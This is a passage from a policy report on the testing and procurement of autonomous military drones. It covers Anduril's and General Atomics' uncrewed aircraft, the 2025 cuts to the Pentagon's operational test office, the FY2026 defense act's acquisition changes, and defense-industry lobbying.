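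The Ghost X has a better record. Anduril says the 3rd Brigade of the 10th Mountain Division flew it for more than 200 hours across nearly 400 sorties. If the crash at Hohenfels was the only one in 400, the true crash rate is probably below about 1.2%, which seems acceptable for a small reconnaissance drone. But the company also described that crash as part of a practice run before the exercise, so it may not be among the 400 sorties, and a sortie count doesn't include failures that nobody filmed. Anduril also claims that the brigade performed "300 percent more effectively" with the drone, which can't be assessed without knowing what the company measured.

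A log of every Altius launch, including trials Anduril had ruled invalid, would do much more to settle whether the company is right. Each entry would need to give the software version, the launch method, whether engineers were trying to break the drone or show a customer that it worked, the criteria for success and the result. Anduril is right if failures cluster in the deliberately hard tests and rarely recur after a repair. But if routine launches fail about as often, or the same fault comes back in later versions, then "fail often" is an excuse. Anduril needn't publish the log, since Russia and China would read it, but it could give it to the Pentagon's testers and let them report the failure rates.

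### The Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Anduril's Fury competes in the largest program of this kind, the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). These uncrewed jets will fly with crewed fighters and carry out strikes, reconnaissance and jamming with little direction from the pilots. The Air Force eventually wants about 1,000 of them. It calls them semi-autonomous because nobody steers them by hand, but whether they count as semi-autonomous weapons under the Pentagon's directive depends on who selects their targets.

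The Air Force paid for part of Anduril's work on its uncrewed fighter. In April 2024 it chose Anduril and General Atomics, an established maker of military drones, and funded the detailed design, manufacture and testing of their aircraft, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force exercises two Collaborative Combat Aircraft option awards*. Northrop Grumman was the clearest example of a company risking its own money in this contest, since it financed its aircraft itself and lost, according to Novelly (2026) in *Anduril, General Atomics get Air Force contracts to build first drone wingmen*.

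General Atomics flew first, in August 2025. According to Losey's *Anduril nears first drone wingman flight, promises early autonomy* (2025), Anduril wanted to fly semi-autonomously from the start, which it said would let it "leapfrog" parts of the testing process. The company gave the extra software work as one reason for flying later, but the damaged engine may have contributed too. In February 2026 the program began testing weapons integration with inert air-to-air missiles. These tests check whether the jet can carry a missile safely, but not whether it can find and hit a target. In early April the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit completed an exercise at Edwards Air Force Base, flying several sorties with the Fury. The exercise let military users handle one of the aircraft before the production decision, but Shephard Media's *Industry makes strides on CCA programme* describes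 its purpose as refining procedures for operating and supplying the aircraft in contested areas.

That same month, a General Atomics prototype crashed shortly after takeoff in California. The company blamed an autopilot that had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and center of gravity. It changed the software and flew again in May, after a pause of about six weeks.

On June 17, 2026, four months ahead of schedule, the Air Force awarded both companies contracts for final development and production. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that the contracts cover three lots and that the service wants at least 150 aircraft by the end of the decade. The price is classified, but Colonel Timothy Helfrich, who runs the program, said it met or beat the goal of roughly $30 million per aircraft. At that price, 150 aircraft would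 cost $4.5 billion. He also said the crash played no part in the decision. This could be a healthy attitude, since a company that loses an order over one test crash will avoid risky tests, but less so if nobody asked why the fault wasn't caught before takeoff.

Helfrich took the early awards as a sign that both aircraft were mature, but the Air Force committed to both designs before much of the testing of what makes them useful in combat. In October, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight* (Stassis, 2026) reported a test in which an F-22 pilot directed a Fury in flight. In November, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported the first flight of several CCAs in formation and their first use of tactics for fighting beyond visual range.

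This is concurrency, though a milder form than the Sergeant York's. The Air Force planned to place its first production order only when the 2027 budget passed, and Military Periscope's *Anduril’s FQ-44 Advances to Production* (2026) notes that Anduril's contract starts with aircraft for further testing. Because the Air Force has two suppliers, it can also shift orders to the other if one company's aircraft disappoints, an option the Army didn't have with Ford. Helfrich said future orders would depend partly on who delivers "capability at speed and scale." If officials mostly measure speed, a supplier that stops to investigate a fault could lose orders to one that carries on.

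Both companies had started building before the award. Anduril opened production in Ohio about four months before its target of July 2026, and General Atomics said on the day it got the contract that its manufacturing was well underway. Because the companies were risking their own money, taxpayers were better protected than under the York contract. But a company with a running production line has the same reason the Army once had to hope that any new fault is minor.

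Outside scrutiny has been limited. GAO's July 2026 annual assessment includes individual reports on 12 Air Force programs but none on CCA.

### Buying the software separately

The Air Force is using separate contracts to buy the software that flies the missions, a policy it calls "software sold separately." In June it chose three of the six companies that may compete, Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace, and gave each a six-month contract to get as close as possible to the standard for first operational use. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force picks Anduril, General Atomics to build first operational CCA drones* (2026), the service will then keep one or two for another six months and choose a winner by summer 2027. It can still order licenses from any of the six, and the winner could lose its place in a large fly-off planned after three years.

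The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a government-owned set of interfaces, makes this possible. Software written to it should run on either aircraft. Before the production awards, Collins tested its software on the General Atomics jet, and Shield AI tested its own on Anduril's.

Running different companies' software on the same aircraft helps an independent tester. If three programs fly the same aircraft through the same scenarios, any difference in the results comes mostly from the software. A tester can't make that comparison when each company delivers one sealed product. The government can also withhold some scenarios from all three companies, and it can replace a bad program without scrapping the aircraft. Having a replacement ready makes the threat to take away future business more believable, and that threat does much to make a contractor look for its own faults.

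Separating the software from the aircraft also creates more to test. Two aircraft and three software programs make six combinations. To rule out a failure rate of 1% or worse for each, the zero-failure rule would require 6 × 299 = 1,794 clean trials, compared with 598 for two aircraft that each come with their own software. Once the Air Force picks one program, the number drops to 598, until the next update. Testers can reuse some results across aircraft, but only if they know which behavior depends on the airframe.

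That is harder to know than the slogan implies, because the aircraft contains software too. The autopilot, which handles basic flying beneath the mission software, caused General Atomics' crash. Suppose the mission software orders a sharp turn just after the jet has fired a missile from one wing, and the autopilot is still using the weight from before the launch. The aircraft could crash even if each program had passed its own tests. The Navy's drone boats had already shown that connecting one company's software to another's vehicle can be dangerous, and that it is hard to say afterwards who was responsible. The Air Force needs someone to test the software and aircraft together, with access to both companies' records.

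That access matters more because Anduril builds one of the aircraft, the Fury, and is competing to supply the software for both. It knows the Fury better than Shield AI or Collins can, and if it handles the data from their flights on the jet, it could learn how their software behaves. It would also have little commercial reason to help them find out why a flight went wrong. The Air Force could deal with this by collecting the flight data itself and giving every competitor the same information about the aircraft. Neither DefenseScoop's nor Air & Space Forces Magazine's report on the June awards mentioned who would hold the flight data.

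## Cuts to the Pentagon's test office in 2025 and after

The operational test office (DOT&E, after its director's title) would be an obvious choice to test the Air Force's new aircraft and software together, since it has no stake in either. But on May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians and 15 military staff. It has since regained some civilian posts, though in January 2026 it still had only about half as many as before the order.

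### The order

Hegseth gave his reasons in a two-page memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that made it harder to get the best weapons to troops quickly. He ordered the office to drop every task the law didn't require. Civilians not keeping one of the 30 posts were to receive dismissal notices within seven days and go on leave, and its senior leaders were to go on leave at once. He put Carroll Quade, the Navy's deputy for testing, in charge.

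Contracting officers also had seven days to end all contractor support. The most important contractor was the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that supplied the office with analysts and managed the Pentagon's raw test data. The institute's president told staff that the Pentagon was "terminating all IDA tasks" for the office, according to *Layoffs loom at Pentagon-funded think tank after Hegseth slashes weapons-testing office*, from CBS News. After 60 days the office could request contractors again, subject to review by the deputy defense secretary.

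Hegseth put the saving at more than $300 million a year, or about 80% of the office's budget of roughly $377 million. Civil servants' salaries can account for very little of that. At an assumed $250,000 a post, including benefits, cutting 96 posts, the largest published count, would save only $24 million. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* (2025) put the number of contract staff at 100 to 200, so saving the other $276 million would mean saving at least $1.4 million for each of them. Either the contracts covered much more than staff time or Hegseth's estimate is too high.

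The Pentagon has not published its calculation. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained in a letter that Hegseth had refused to give Congress any analysis behind the cuts or the saving (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2025). GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department as a whole shed over 78,000 civilian employees in 2025 without consistently analyzing the effects, although the law requires it to.

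### How many people left

In its June 2026 audit of the reorganization, GAO counted 89 authorized civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Early news reports described a smaller cut, of just over half, because they also counted military staff.

| Count | Before | Ordered | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts, GAO's table | 89 | 30 | 66% |
| Authorized civilian posts, GAO's slides | 126 | 30 | 76% |
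| Civilian employees, CBS News | 118 | 30 | 75% |
| Civilians and military staff, early press reports | 94 | 46 | 51% |

Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) reports that the office had 94 people before the cut, including 82 civilians, which leaves 12 in uniform. Hegseth allowed the office 15 military staff, so the whole cut fell on civilians.

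GAO's two figures are harder to reconcile. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns*, 106 of the 126 posts were filled at the time of the order. The 37 posts missing from GAO's table may have belonged to two directorates that the reorganization abolished. Some may also have been held by civilians on the military services' payroll, whom Hegseth sent back.

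Staffing recovered unevenly. By January 2026, the cyber unit had nine of its original ten posts and the space and strategic unit had nine of 14, but the land warfare unit had only five of 19. That unit would presumably handle many of the small drones and ground robots that soldiers and marines use.

Excluding its front office, the test office had 72 posts to cover 265 programs before the cuts, or 3.7 programs per post. In January 2026, it had 37 posts for 173 programs, or 4.7 per post. If the office had kept all 265 programs, each post would have had 7.2. These ratios understate the loss because they leave out the contractors, who probably outnumbered the civil servants.

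### Why the oversight list shrank

The number of programs whose testing the office oversees fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that GAO found several reasons for the drop. Some programs had finished testing, and the Pentagon had canceled or merged others. For the rest, the office decided that oversight was no longer necessary. The office's loss of staff is a likely influence only in this last group. The article does not give the number of programs for each reason.

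Ordinary turnover probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Programs finish testing every year, but the list stayed between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal 2021 to 2024 because new ones replaced them. Then it lost 92 programs, or 35%, in one year. One innocent explanation is that the office had let finished programs accumulate on the list and removed them all when Hegseth told it to drop unnecessary work.

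On August 5, 2025, the Pentagon told Warren that the office oversaw 251 programs. Two days later the office posted a new list, dated July 31, that left out 94 of them, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025). Because of the timing, Warren and Norcross feared that the Pentagon's answer had been "purposely inaccurate," though whoever drafted it may simply have used the old list. The Project on Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, counted 152 programs on the new public list. GAO's total of 173 is higher, probably because the public list was only an extract.

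The removed programs that Warren and Norcross named include missile-warning satellites, an early warning radar and the Future Long Range Assault Aircraft, a crewed successor to some of the Army's Black Hawk helicopters. They objected especially to removing the aircraft, because the Army wanted to speed up the program before testing was complete. None of the programs they named is an autonomous weapon.

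### Programs that were never on it

Many autonomous weapons are too cheap to qualify for the list automatically. The law requires the office to oversee programs that cost more than $525 million to develop, in 2020 dollars, or more than $3 billion to buy. BlackSea's drone boats, with at least $160 million in Navy money, are far below both thresholds. Most of Replicator's systems would be too, since about a dozen of them shared roughly $1 billion. The Air Force's first 150 uncrewed fighters, at about $4.5 billion, would exceed the purchase threshold.

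The director or the defense secretary can also designate a smaller program as a major one, according to POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*. A cheap drone that could kill the wrong people is a good candidate. But an office with too few staff, under orders to drop anything the law doesn't require, has little reason to take on more work.

Even an expensive program can avoid the test office's oversight if it uses the middle tier of acquisition, because the law doesn't explicitly put these fast-track programs under the office. Congress gave the office $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to oversee more of them. As of February 2026, the office's oversight list included 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programs. GAO counted 23 large programs on the track that year, so at least eight large programs were missing from the list.

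The services' own agencies can still test these weapons, and the directive on autonomy requires testing on every track. But nobody outside the service has to approve the test plan and report the results to Congress. A program manager who expects a bad report therefore has a reason to choose the fast track besides the legitimate one of saving time.

The reorganization also abolished the directorate that handled policy and emerging technologies. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on testing AI left out generative AI and reinforcement learning, and the test office's 2023 plan called for updated guidance on AI-enabled systems, which still has to be written. The test office used to publish AI guidance jointly with the Pentagon's AI office, which has also lost staff.

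### What the office can no longer do well

The office still has its legal powers over major programs. But GAO found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle, some of it in fields they didn't know.

The staff told GAO of gaps in electronic warfare expertise in particular, which is a problem for drone testing. Jamming defeated many American drones in Ukraine, and a test without realistic jamming would have missed their main weakness. A reviewer who doesn't know how an enemy would jam a radio link may approve such a test without noticing the flaw.

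Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the office gave the services statistical advice on choosing a sample of test flights they could afford. It also checked that the data supported the conclusions.

After the contracts were stopped, staff also had trouble getting test data for about two months, because the Institute for Defense Analyses managed the central data store. During that time, they were taking over programs from colleagues who had left. The office also lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to review classified weapons. GAO suggested that Congress consider whether the Pentagon needs its own data store.

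The office's leadership also became less senior. Its deputy directors had been senior executives, roughly equal to two-star generals, and their rank made the services take the office more seriously. Hegseth's order left room for only one senior executive, so lower-ranking staff took on the deputies' work alongside their own. The current director told GAO that he wanted to turn these jobs into senior supervisory posts, still below the old rank.

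GAO warned that weapons could reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls," but did not report a case of this happening. Such a case may take years to appear. The test office could never veto production, so even at full strength it might have documented a fault without preventing the Pentagon from fielding the weapon.

### Golden Dome

Shortly before Hegseth's order, the office had put Golden Dome, President Trump's $175 billion missile defense project, on its oversight list. Anonymous sources cited in *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) said this frustrated senior leaders and was the final provocation. But they treated it as one cause among several, including the office's old tensions with the military services and the administration's eagerness for quick successes.

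Zacharias and another former official also suspected that the Pentagon wanted to field projects such as Golden Dome very quickly. "No testers, no failures," Zacharias said, and asked how a main contractor could lose in that situation. He is right about the contractors' interests, but neither he nor Albon's sources accused any company of asking for the cuts.

Later events are consistent with the suspicion. In August 2025, Quade told Warren that the office would work with "relevant stakeholders" to decide how closely to oversee the project. If those stakeholders include the project's managers, the managers have a say in their own supervision. The list posted that month also dropped several missile-warning programs that could supply Golden Dome with tracking data.

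Officials may also have been planning a cut before the office listed Golden Dome. Hegseth wrote that an internal study had recommended the new staffing level, and the Pentagon later acknowledged that the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, took part in its review. The president of the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote to staff that the institute had faced uncertainty for months, although it had thought such a drastic outcome unlikely. If a cut was already planned, the listing may have made it deeper or brought it forward. The study's date would help show whether the plan came first, but the Pentagon has not released the study.

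The office may have had no choice about listing Golden Dome. The program's estimated price is 58 times the $3 billion threshold, so the law requires the office to oversee it if it counts as one major program. Much of it could go without that oversight if it counts instead as a collection of smaller or fast-track programs. Such a gap would be risky in missile defense because heavy attacks leave little time for a human decision, and because the Army and Raytheon badly overstated Patriot's success in 1991 when they judged it themselves.

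### Was the office slowing weapons down?

The Pentagon argued publicly that the office duplicated others' work and delayed weapons. Each service has its own operational testers, and the Pentagon said the change would give the services "greater trust." In a video that DefenseScoop reported on, Hegseth said the aim was "that warfighters get what they need faster."

Some of this criticism is fair. Frank Kendall, a former Air Force secretary and chief weapons buyer, said the office's scope had grown over the years and that scaling it back might make some sense. He called the office burdensome but thought it added value. Zacharias, who opposed the cuts, said a program's master test plan had to go through many rounds of revision to make sure it left nothing important out, which presumably takes time.

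The charge of duplication is weaker. In 1985, the Army's test agency and the operational test office reviewed the same data on the Sergeant York. The Army's agency found that the gun met the Army's standard, while the office found it ineffective in combat. The second review was useful because the reviewer didn't work for the Army. William LaPlante, who ran Pentagon purchasing under President Biden, doubted that the Air Force's own test center would always have the clout to get a fault fixed.

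In its December 2025 audit, GAO attributed delays mainly to unrealistic program plans, but it also found problems in how the Pentagon tests weapons. Air Force test officials told GAO that, historically, testers usually didn't share their findings until the final report was signed. In the meantime, a contractor could keep building on a design the testers already knew was faulty. The policies covering most weapons spending also did little to require repeated rounds of testing or to give testers access to contractors' digital models.

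These faults do cause delay, and Hegseth's order fixes none of them. Bringing testers in earlier and sharing results as they come in would probably take more of the testers' time, at least at first. GAO made 13 recommendations along these lines. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, but according to Warren and Norcross, the Pentagon had carried out none of them by August 2026. GAO's annual assessment that summer found that immature technology and staff shortages were slowing the faster acquisition tracks, as MeriTalk reported.

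But GAO's December audit compared the Pentagon's policies with the practices of leading companies. It did not measure how many weeks the office's approvals add to a program, so it can't show that they add none. A better case for the cuts would include that figure, along with examples of programs the office had delayed without good reason.

Hegseth later gave a different defense of the wider policy when he announced an overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said. That reasoning works when troops need a weapon now and have nothing better, but it works less well when the risk is an undiscovered fault, because the troops then face it in combat. In a memo that month, he also told the department to reduce test oversight further.

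The cuts save little compared with the more than $2.4 trillion the Pentagon plans to spend on its most expensive weapons. At $300 million a year, they would save $3.6 billion over twelve years, roughly the time a major program now takes to deliver. That is 0.15% of the planned spending. The Sergeant York alone cost $1.445 billion, unadjusted for inflation, which equals nearly five years of the savings. The cuts will cost more than they save if the lost oversight lets even a few such programs run on too long.

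### Congress and the missing reports

Some Republicans also had doubts. Senator Roger Wicker, who chairs the Senate Armed Services Committee, told reporters in June 2025 that he had questions about a cut that "would amount to a reversal of congressional policy." To protect the office, Congress then included Section 904 in the defense act for fiscal 2026. The section requires the defense secretary to request enough money each year for the director to carry out his legal duties, and for contracts with federally funded research centers such as the Institute for Defense Analyses. But it sets no minimum number of staff. The Pentagon later proposed a two-thirds budget cut for fiscal 2027, and it could argue that the remaining third is enough.

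Congress also told the office to report, within 60 days of the 2026 spending law, on how the reorganization had affected testing, but the office had not done so by May 2026. GAO made no formal recommendations in its June audit, but it raised the question of whether Congress should explicitly require the office to oversee fast-track and classified programs. That requirement would close the gap in oversight of middle-tier programs, provided the office had enough staff.

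On July 30, 2026, the office removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its website. According to Responsible Statecraft's *Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*, the Pentagon said adversaries could use AI to combine scattered, unclassified facts into detailed profiles of American weaknesses. This is a real danger, and AI has made such work much easier. But the reports had been public for years, so a serious adversary would already have copies. The office also left many of the files online, and POGO could still open them on August 17.

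Removing the reports hurts American outsiders more. Journalists and many congressional staff lack the military access card that the office now requires to view its current oversight list. POGO has archived the old reports. The law requires each annual report to have an unclassified version that needs no special handling, but an official would not tell Responsible Statecraft whether the public would see those versions.

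Warren and Norcross wrote to Hegseth again on August 12, 2026, relying heavily on GAO's June audit. Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported their demand for answers. They urged Hegseth to reverse the cuts and restore the reports, and asked him to answer 26 questions by August 26 (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, 2026). One question was whether the military services or the defense industry had helped choose the programs that left the oversight list. By Warren's count, those programs were worth at least $74.5 billion.

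## Lobbying over the rules for buying and testing weapons

Outsiders can rarely tell whether companies influenced a Pentagon decision, such as the removals from the test office's list. Influence on Congress is easier to trace because Congress publishes drafts of its laws. Its defense policy act for fiscal 2026 changed many rules on buying weapons and a few on testing them.

*National Defense Authorization Act for FY 2026 Emphasizes Reforms, Speed, and Efficiencies* (Berger, Vera and Johnson, 2026) traces the act's most far-reaching changes to two earlier bills. One was Senator Wicker's FoRGED Act. Its December 2024 draft, on the U.S. Senate's website, begins with a list of procurement laws to repeal. The other was the SPEED Act, which House members introduced in June 2025 as *H.R. 3838* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

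The committees didn't fight much over these rules. According to the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*, the committee approved its version 26 to 1 in July 2025. Leaders of the two armed services committees then negotiated the final text without a formal conference. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA* records that they released it on December 8 and that the House passed it two days later, 312 to 112. President Trump signed the act, which runs to more than 3,000 pages, on December 18.

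### From bill to law

Much of the argument concerned the Truth in Negotiations Act of 1962. This law requires a company to disclose its cost and price data, and certify that they are accurate, complete and current, when a contract is large enough and competition is weak. If the data turn out to be wrong, the government can get the price adjusted.

*How Acquisition Reform Could Make Military AI More Expensive and Less Safe* (Toh and Gledhill, 2025) criticized the drafts while Congress was debating them. *An Industry Guide to the FY2026 NDAA* (Field, 2025) later explained which provisions had survived. In the table, a "nontraditional" contractor is roughly one that does little business under the Pentagon's full accounting rules.

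| Subject | Proposed in 2025 | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Certified cost data | Both chambers: required only above $10 million | Enacted |
| Nontraditional contractors' cost data and accounting | Senate: exempt them | Enacted, though the Pentagon can waive the exemption |
| Nontraditional contractors' products | Senate: treat everything they sell as commercial | Dropped |
| Other transaction agreements | Senate: allow large-scale production without a prototype first | Broad expansion dropped; experimentation added as a permitted use |
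| Test pathway | Senate: a flexible alternative that relies heavily on companies' own tests | A pathway enacted, without guaranteed access |
| Digital test environment | House: create one | Assessments and planning only |
| Repair data | Both chambers: a military "right to repair" | Dropped |

The threshold for requiring cost data from contractors rose from $2.5 million to $10 million for Pentagon contracts entered into after June 30, 2026 (Inside Government Contracts, *The $10 Million TINA Threshold Is Now in Effect*, 2026). The original 1962 threshold of $100,000 would be about $1.1 million in today's money, so the new threshold is roughly nine times as high after inflation.

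For autonomous weapons, the exemption for nontraditional contractors probably matters more, because the big contracts exceed $10 million anyway. A company qualifies if it has had no contract for a year under full cost accounting standards, which govern the costs it may charge to the government. The act also raised the threshold for full coverage from $50 million to $100 million, and Nextgov's *NDAA* (2026) reports that contracts below $35 million no longer fall under the standards at all. A growing company can therefore take on more military work before it loses its nontraditional status. Toh and Gledhill thought Anduril and Microsoft might qualify.

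In Laffont and Tirole's model of contracts, the government sees at least the final cost, but it may not reliably see that cost when a company is exempt.

The test pathway was Section 805 of the Senate's bill and became Section 218 of the act. The act's own Section 805 is about repair data, according to Briefing Papers' *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Toh and Gledhill objected that the Senate's version would replace requirements set at the start with a looser process and blur the line between developmental and operational testing. The final law creates a pathway "for new warfighting capabilities," according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary*. Field writes that the pathway is open to certain software programs and fast-moving technologies.

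The pathway's scope may already be shrinking. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee's draft for the following year, would replace the pathway's reference to "software and covered hardware" with a reference to the Pentagon's software acquisition track. That change would apparently leave less room for drones that count mainly as hardware.

The act could also affect testing indirectly. It rewrote the purpose of the whole purchasing system to stress "expeditiously" equipping the armed forces, and Berger and colleagues note that this purpose applies to the director of operational testing too. An official who thinks the director is asking for too many trials can now cite the statute.

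The act also raised the cost at which a weapon counts as a "major system," from $540 million to $1.3 billion for purchases, according to HKA, a consulting firm. This change should release few weapons, if any, from operational testing. The testing law, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *Operational test and evaluation of defense acquisition programs*, applies to major programs that buy major systems, and the purchase threshold for a major program was already $3 billion.

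### What companies asked for

Toh and Gledhill report that the defense industry broadly supported the bill's changes. The industry has also opposed reforms in the opposite direction, such as lowering the threshold for cost data to $750,000. Established manufacturers objected to the right to repair because they feared losing intellectual property. Newer companies have made a broader case, with Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, arguing that the West had "empirically lost deterrence" against China and blaming regulation and bureaucracy.

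The administration wanted many of the same things. When the Pentagon announced its purchasing strategy in November 2025, it blamed the Truth in Negotiations Act for slow contracts and promised to apply the law less. Toh and Ayoub quote its plan to leave cost and quality to the "competitive pressures of the market." Competition helps less with quality than with cost, because the buyer can't fully judge a weapon's quality before a war.

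No company appears in these accounts as having asked for the new test pathway, or for weaker tests of any particular weapon.

### What companies spent

Toh and Ayoub give lobbying totals for 2025. The last column divides them by each company's defense revenue in fiscal 2025.

| Company | Lobbying | Defense revenue | Lobbying per $1 million of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lockheed Martin | $11.7 million | $76 billion | $150 |
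| RTX (formerly Raytheon) | $10.6 million | $35 billion | $300 |
| Palantir | $4.4 million | $903 million | $4,900 |
| Anduril | $1.7 million | $912 million | $1,900 |

The established companies spent slightly less on lobbying than in 2020, while Palantir roughly doubled its spending and Anduril tripled it. The newcomers spend far more relative to their defense sales. Part of the gap would exist for any small company, since a meeting with a senator costs about the same whether the company sells $1 billion or $76 billion of weapons. Palantir also has business with immigration authorities and other civilian agencies to protect.

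These figures don't show how much the companies spent on lobbying about testing, because American lobbying reports list the issues a company raised but give only its total spending. The four companies together spent $28.4 million, and anywhere from almost none to a large part of that could have gone to lobbying on test rules. The totals also exclude what trade associations spent on the companies' behalf.

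### The Brennan Center's study

The lobbying figures come from Toh and Ayoub's March 2026 study for the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University. The study's main original work is an analysis of federal procurement records, in which they calculated median annual growth since 2016 for each of the 100 contractors with the highest defense revenue in 2025. Anduril ranked first, at 143%, and Palantir fifth, at 54%.

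This comparison uses the 100 largest contractors of 2025, so it leaves out companies that shrank or failed before then. At least four of the ten fastest growers are construction firms, so rapid growth is also not unique to technology companies.

Toh and Ayoub's second comparison is fairer. They started from the year each company passed $10 million in defense revenue and compared its growth with that of the 20 contractors closest to it in size at that time. Palantir and Anduril both far outgrew their comparison groups. Palantir grew from $15 million in 2011 to $903 million in 2025, or about 34% a year on average, and Anduril grew from $27 million in 2019 to $912 million in 2025, or about 80% a year.

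But the study picked these two companies because they had done well, and it didn't estimate how much of their growth came from lobbying. Good products, the war in Ukraine and official enthusiasm for AI would all produce the same growth. The study is better evidence of how much the two companies now stand to gain from the rules than of why they grew.

### Other routes to influence

Companies have cheaper and perhaps more effective ways to shape policy than hiring lobbyists. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired a national commission on AI that Congress set up in 2018. Toh and Ayoub report that more than 100 of its recommendations became law in 2021. In 2025, the Army made four technology executives, including Sankar and an executive from OpenAI, lieutenant colonels in its reserve to advise on AI. The Army says they will have no part in its contracts with companies, but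 they could still persuade it to buy more of the kinds of products their employers sell.

People also move between contractors and the government. Michael Obadal, a former senior director at Anduril, became under secretary of the Army in September 2025, with responsibility for its purchasing strategy. He promised to give up his remaining stock and to stay out of most matters that affect Anduril's finances. James Ambrose, who defended the Sergeant York from the same post in the 1980s, had come from the company that built it. In the other direction, Public Citizen's *A.I. Joe* points to Christian Brose, Anduril's chief strategy officer, who was once staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee. His knowledge of how that committee writes a bill is useful to Anduril, but it isn't evidence that he wrote any part of this one.

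Recusal keeps an official out of decisions about a particular company, but it does much less to limit his influence over general rules. An official who believes that testing takes too long, because he saw it from inside a start-up, can act on that belief without handling any of his former employer's contracts.

Toh and Gledhill found that some of the defense industry's largest contributions in the 2024 elections went to the leaders of the two armed services committees, which help write the rules for buying and testing weapons. In August 2025, AI investors and companies set up Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes politicians who want to slow AI down. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. The group's backers include Marc Andreessen and Joe Lonsdale, early investors in Anduril, and the value of their stakes depends on future military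 sales. Andreessen also advised the incoming Trump administration on candidates for defense and intelligence posts. The group says it targets AI regulation in general, of which weapons testing is at most a small part.

Finally, established contractors have long spread production, and the jobs it brings, over many congressional districts. Anduril has opened factories in Mississippi and Georgia and announced plans for Ohio and Rhode Island. Wicker, the Senate committee's chairman, represents Mississippi, and Jack Reed, its senior Democrat, represents Rhode Island. This overlap is only weak evidence of political influence. Rhode Island also has the Navy's main undersea research center, which gives a company that builds underwater drones a practical reason to locate there. Neither senator has acted as if beholden to Anduril. Wicker questioned the cuts to the test office, and Reed co-sponsored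 the bill that would put senior review of autonomous weapons into law.

### Whether lobbying changed the law

When a company lobbies for a rule and gets it, the company may have changed officials' minds or only supported what they already wanted to do. The proposal's history can help show which happened. Lobbying probably mattered if officials had opposed the idea or shown no interest in it and the text changed soon after a company asked, but it probably mattered less if officials had proposed the same thing earlier for their own reasons.

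By this standard, the test pathway looks like something officials already wanted. In May 2024, more than a year before the Senate's bill, a House subcommittee proposed having the Defense Innovation Unit run such a pathway as a pilot (DiNardo, 2024, *CITI mark-up assigns DIU to establish testing and evaluation pilot program*). GAO, which has no commercial stake, also criticized the Pentagon's testing policies. Even the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) argued in its *2025 Annual Report* that testing had to adapt to complex software. The report also welcomed "partnering with industry," but that endorsement counts for less because the office was describing Hegseth's strategy a few months after he had cut its staff.

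None of this rules out earlier influence. A company could have suggested the idea to a congressional aide in 2023, and no public record would show it.

Lobbying's effect on the threshold for cost data is harder to judge. Industry wanted a higher threshold, but so did the Pentagon and both chambers of Congress, which had been loosening the law since the 1990s. Lobbying could have affected the amount, say by making it $10 million instead of $5 million, but no one could detect that now.

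The removal of the right to repair is the best evidence that companies changed the text. Both chambers' bills contained versions of it, which would have altered existing intellectual property rights. Manufacturers objected, and the negotiators took it out. The negotiators said the Pentagon's trouble getting technical data came from its own poor planning, not from a gap in the law. They may have believed this, but it was also the view manufacturers would have wanted them to hold. The final text instead requires the Pentagon to find the gaps in its repair data and ask contractors for options to fill them, on terms the contractors may propose.

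That fight was about maintenance, but it matters to testers because they often need the same company's cooperation to get data. Field also lists stronger government data rights in general among the proposals Congress dropped.

Industry has also blocked some changes to the rules. Since the 1990s, a product has counted as commercial if it is "of a type" that the public uses, even if it is meant mainly for the military. The Pentagon has argued for a narrower definition, covering only products that sell in substantial quantities on the open market. Industry opposed this, and the broad definition still stands. Because officials and companies disagreed, this outcome is better evidence of industry influence than any rule both sides supported.

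But companies lost some of what they might have liked, including automatic commercial status for nontraditional contractors. Congress also gave special exemptions to the newer companies, which compete with Lockheed Martin and spend much less on lobbying, and this suggests that money alone did not decide the outcome.

Lobbying can be worthwhile even if its effect is weak. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rule change would be worth $50 million to Anduril. The company's 2025 lobbying budget would pay for itself if it raised the chance of that change by 3.4 percentage points. Nobody could detect such a small effect by studying the history of a single law. Researchers would need to compare many proposals that were lobbied for heavily or lightly, and account for how popular each one was at the start.

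### Do the old rules keep new firms out?

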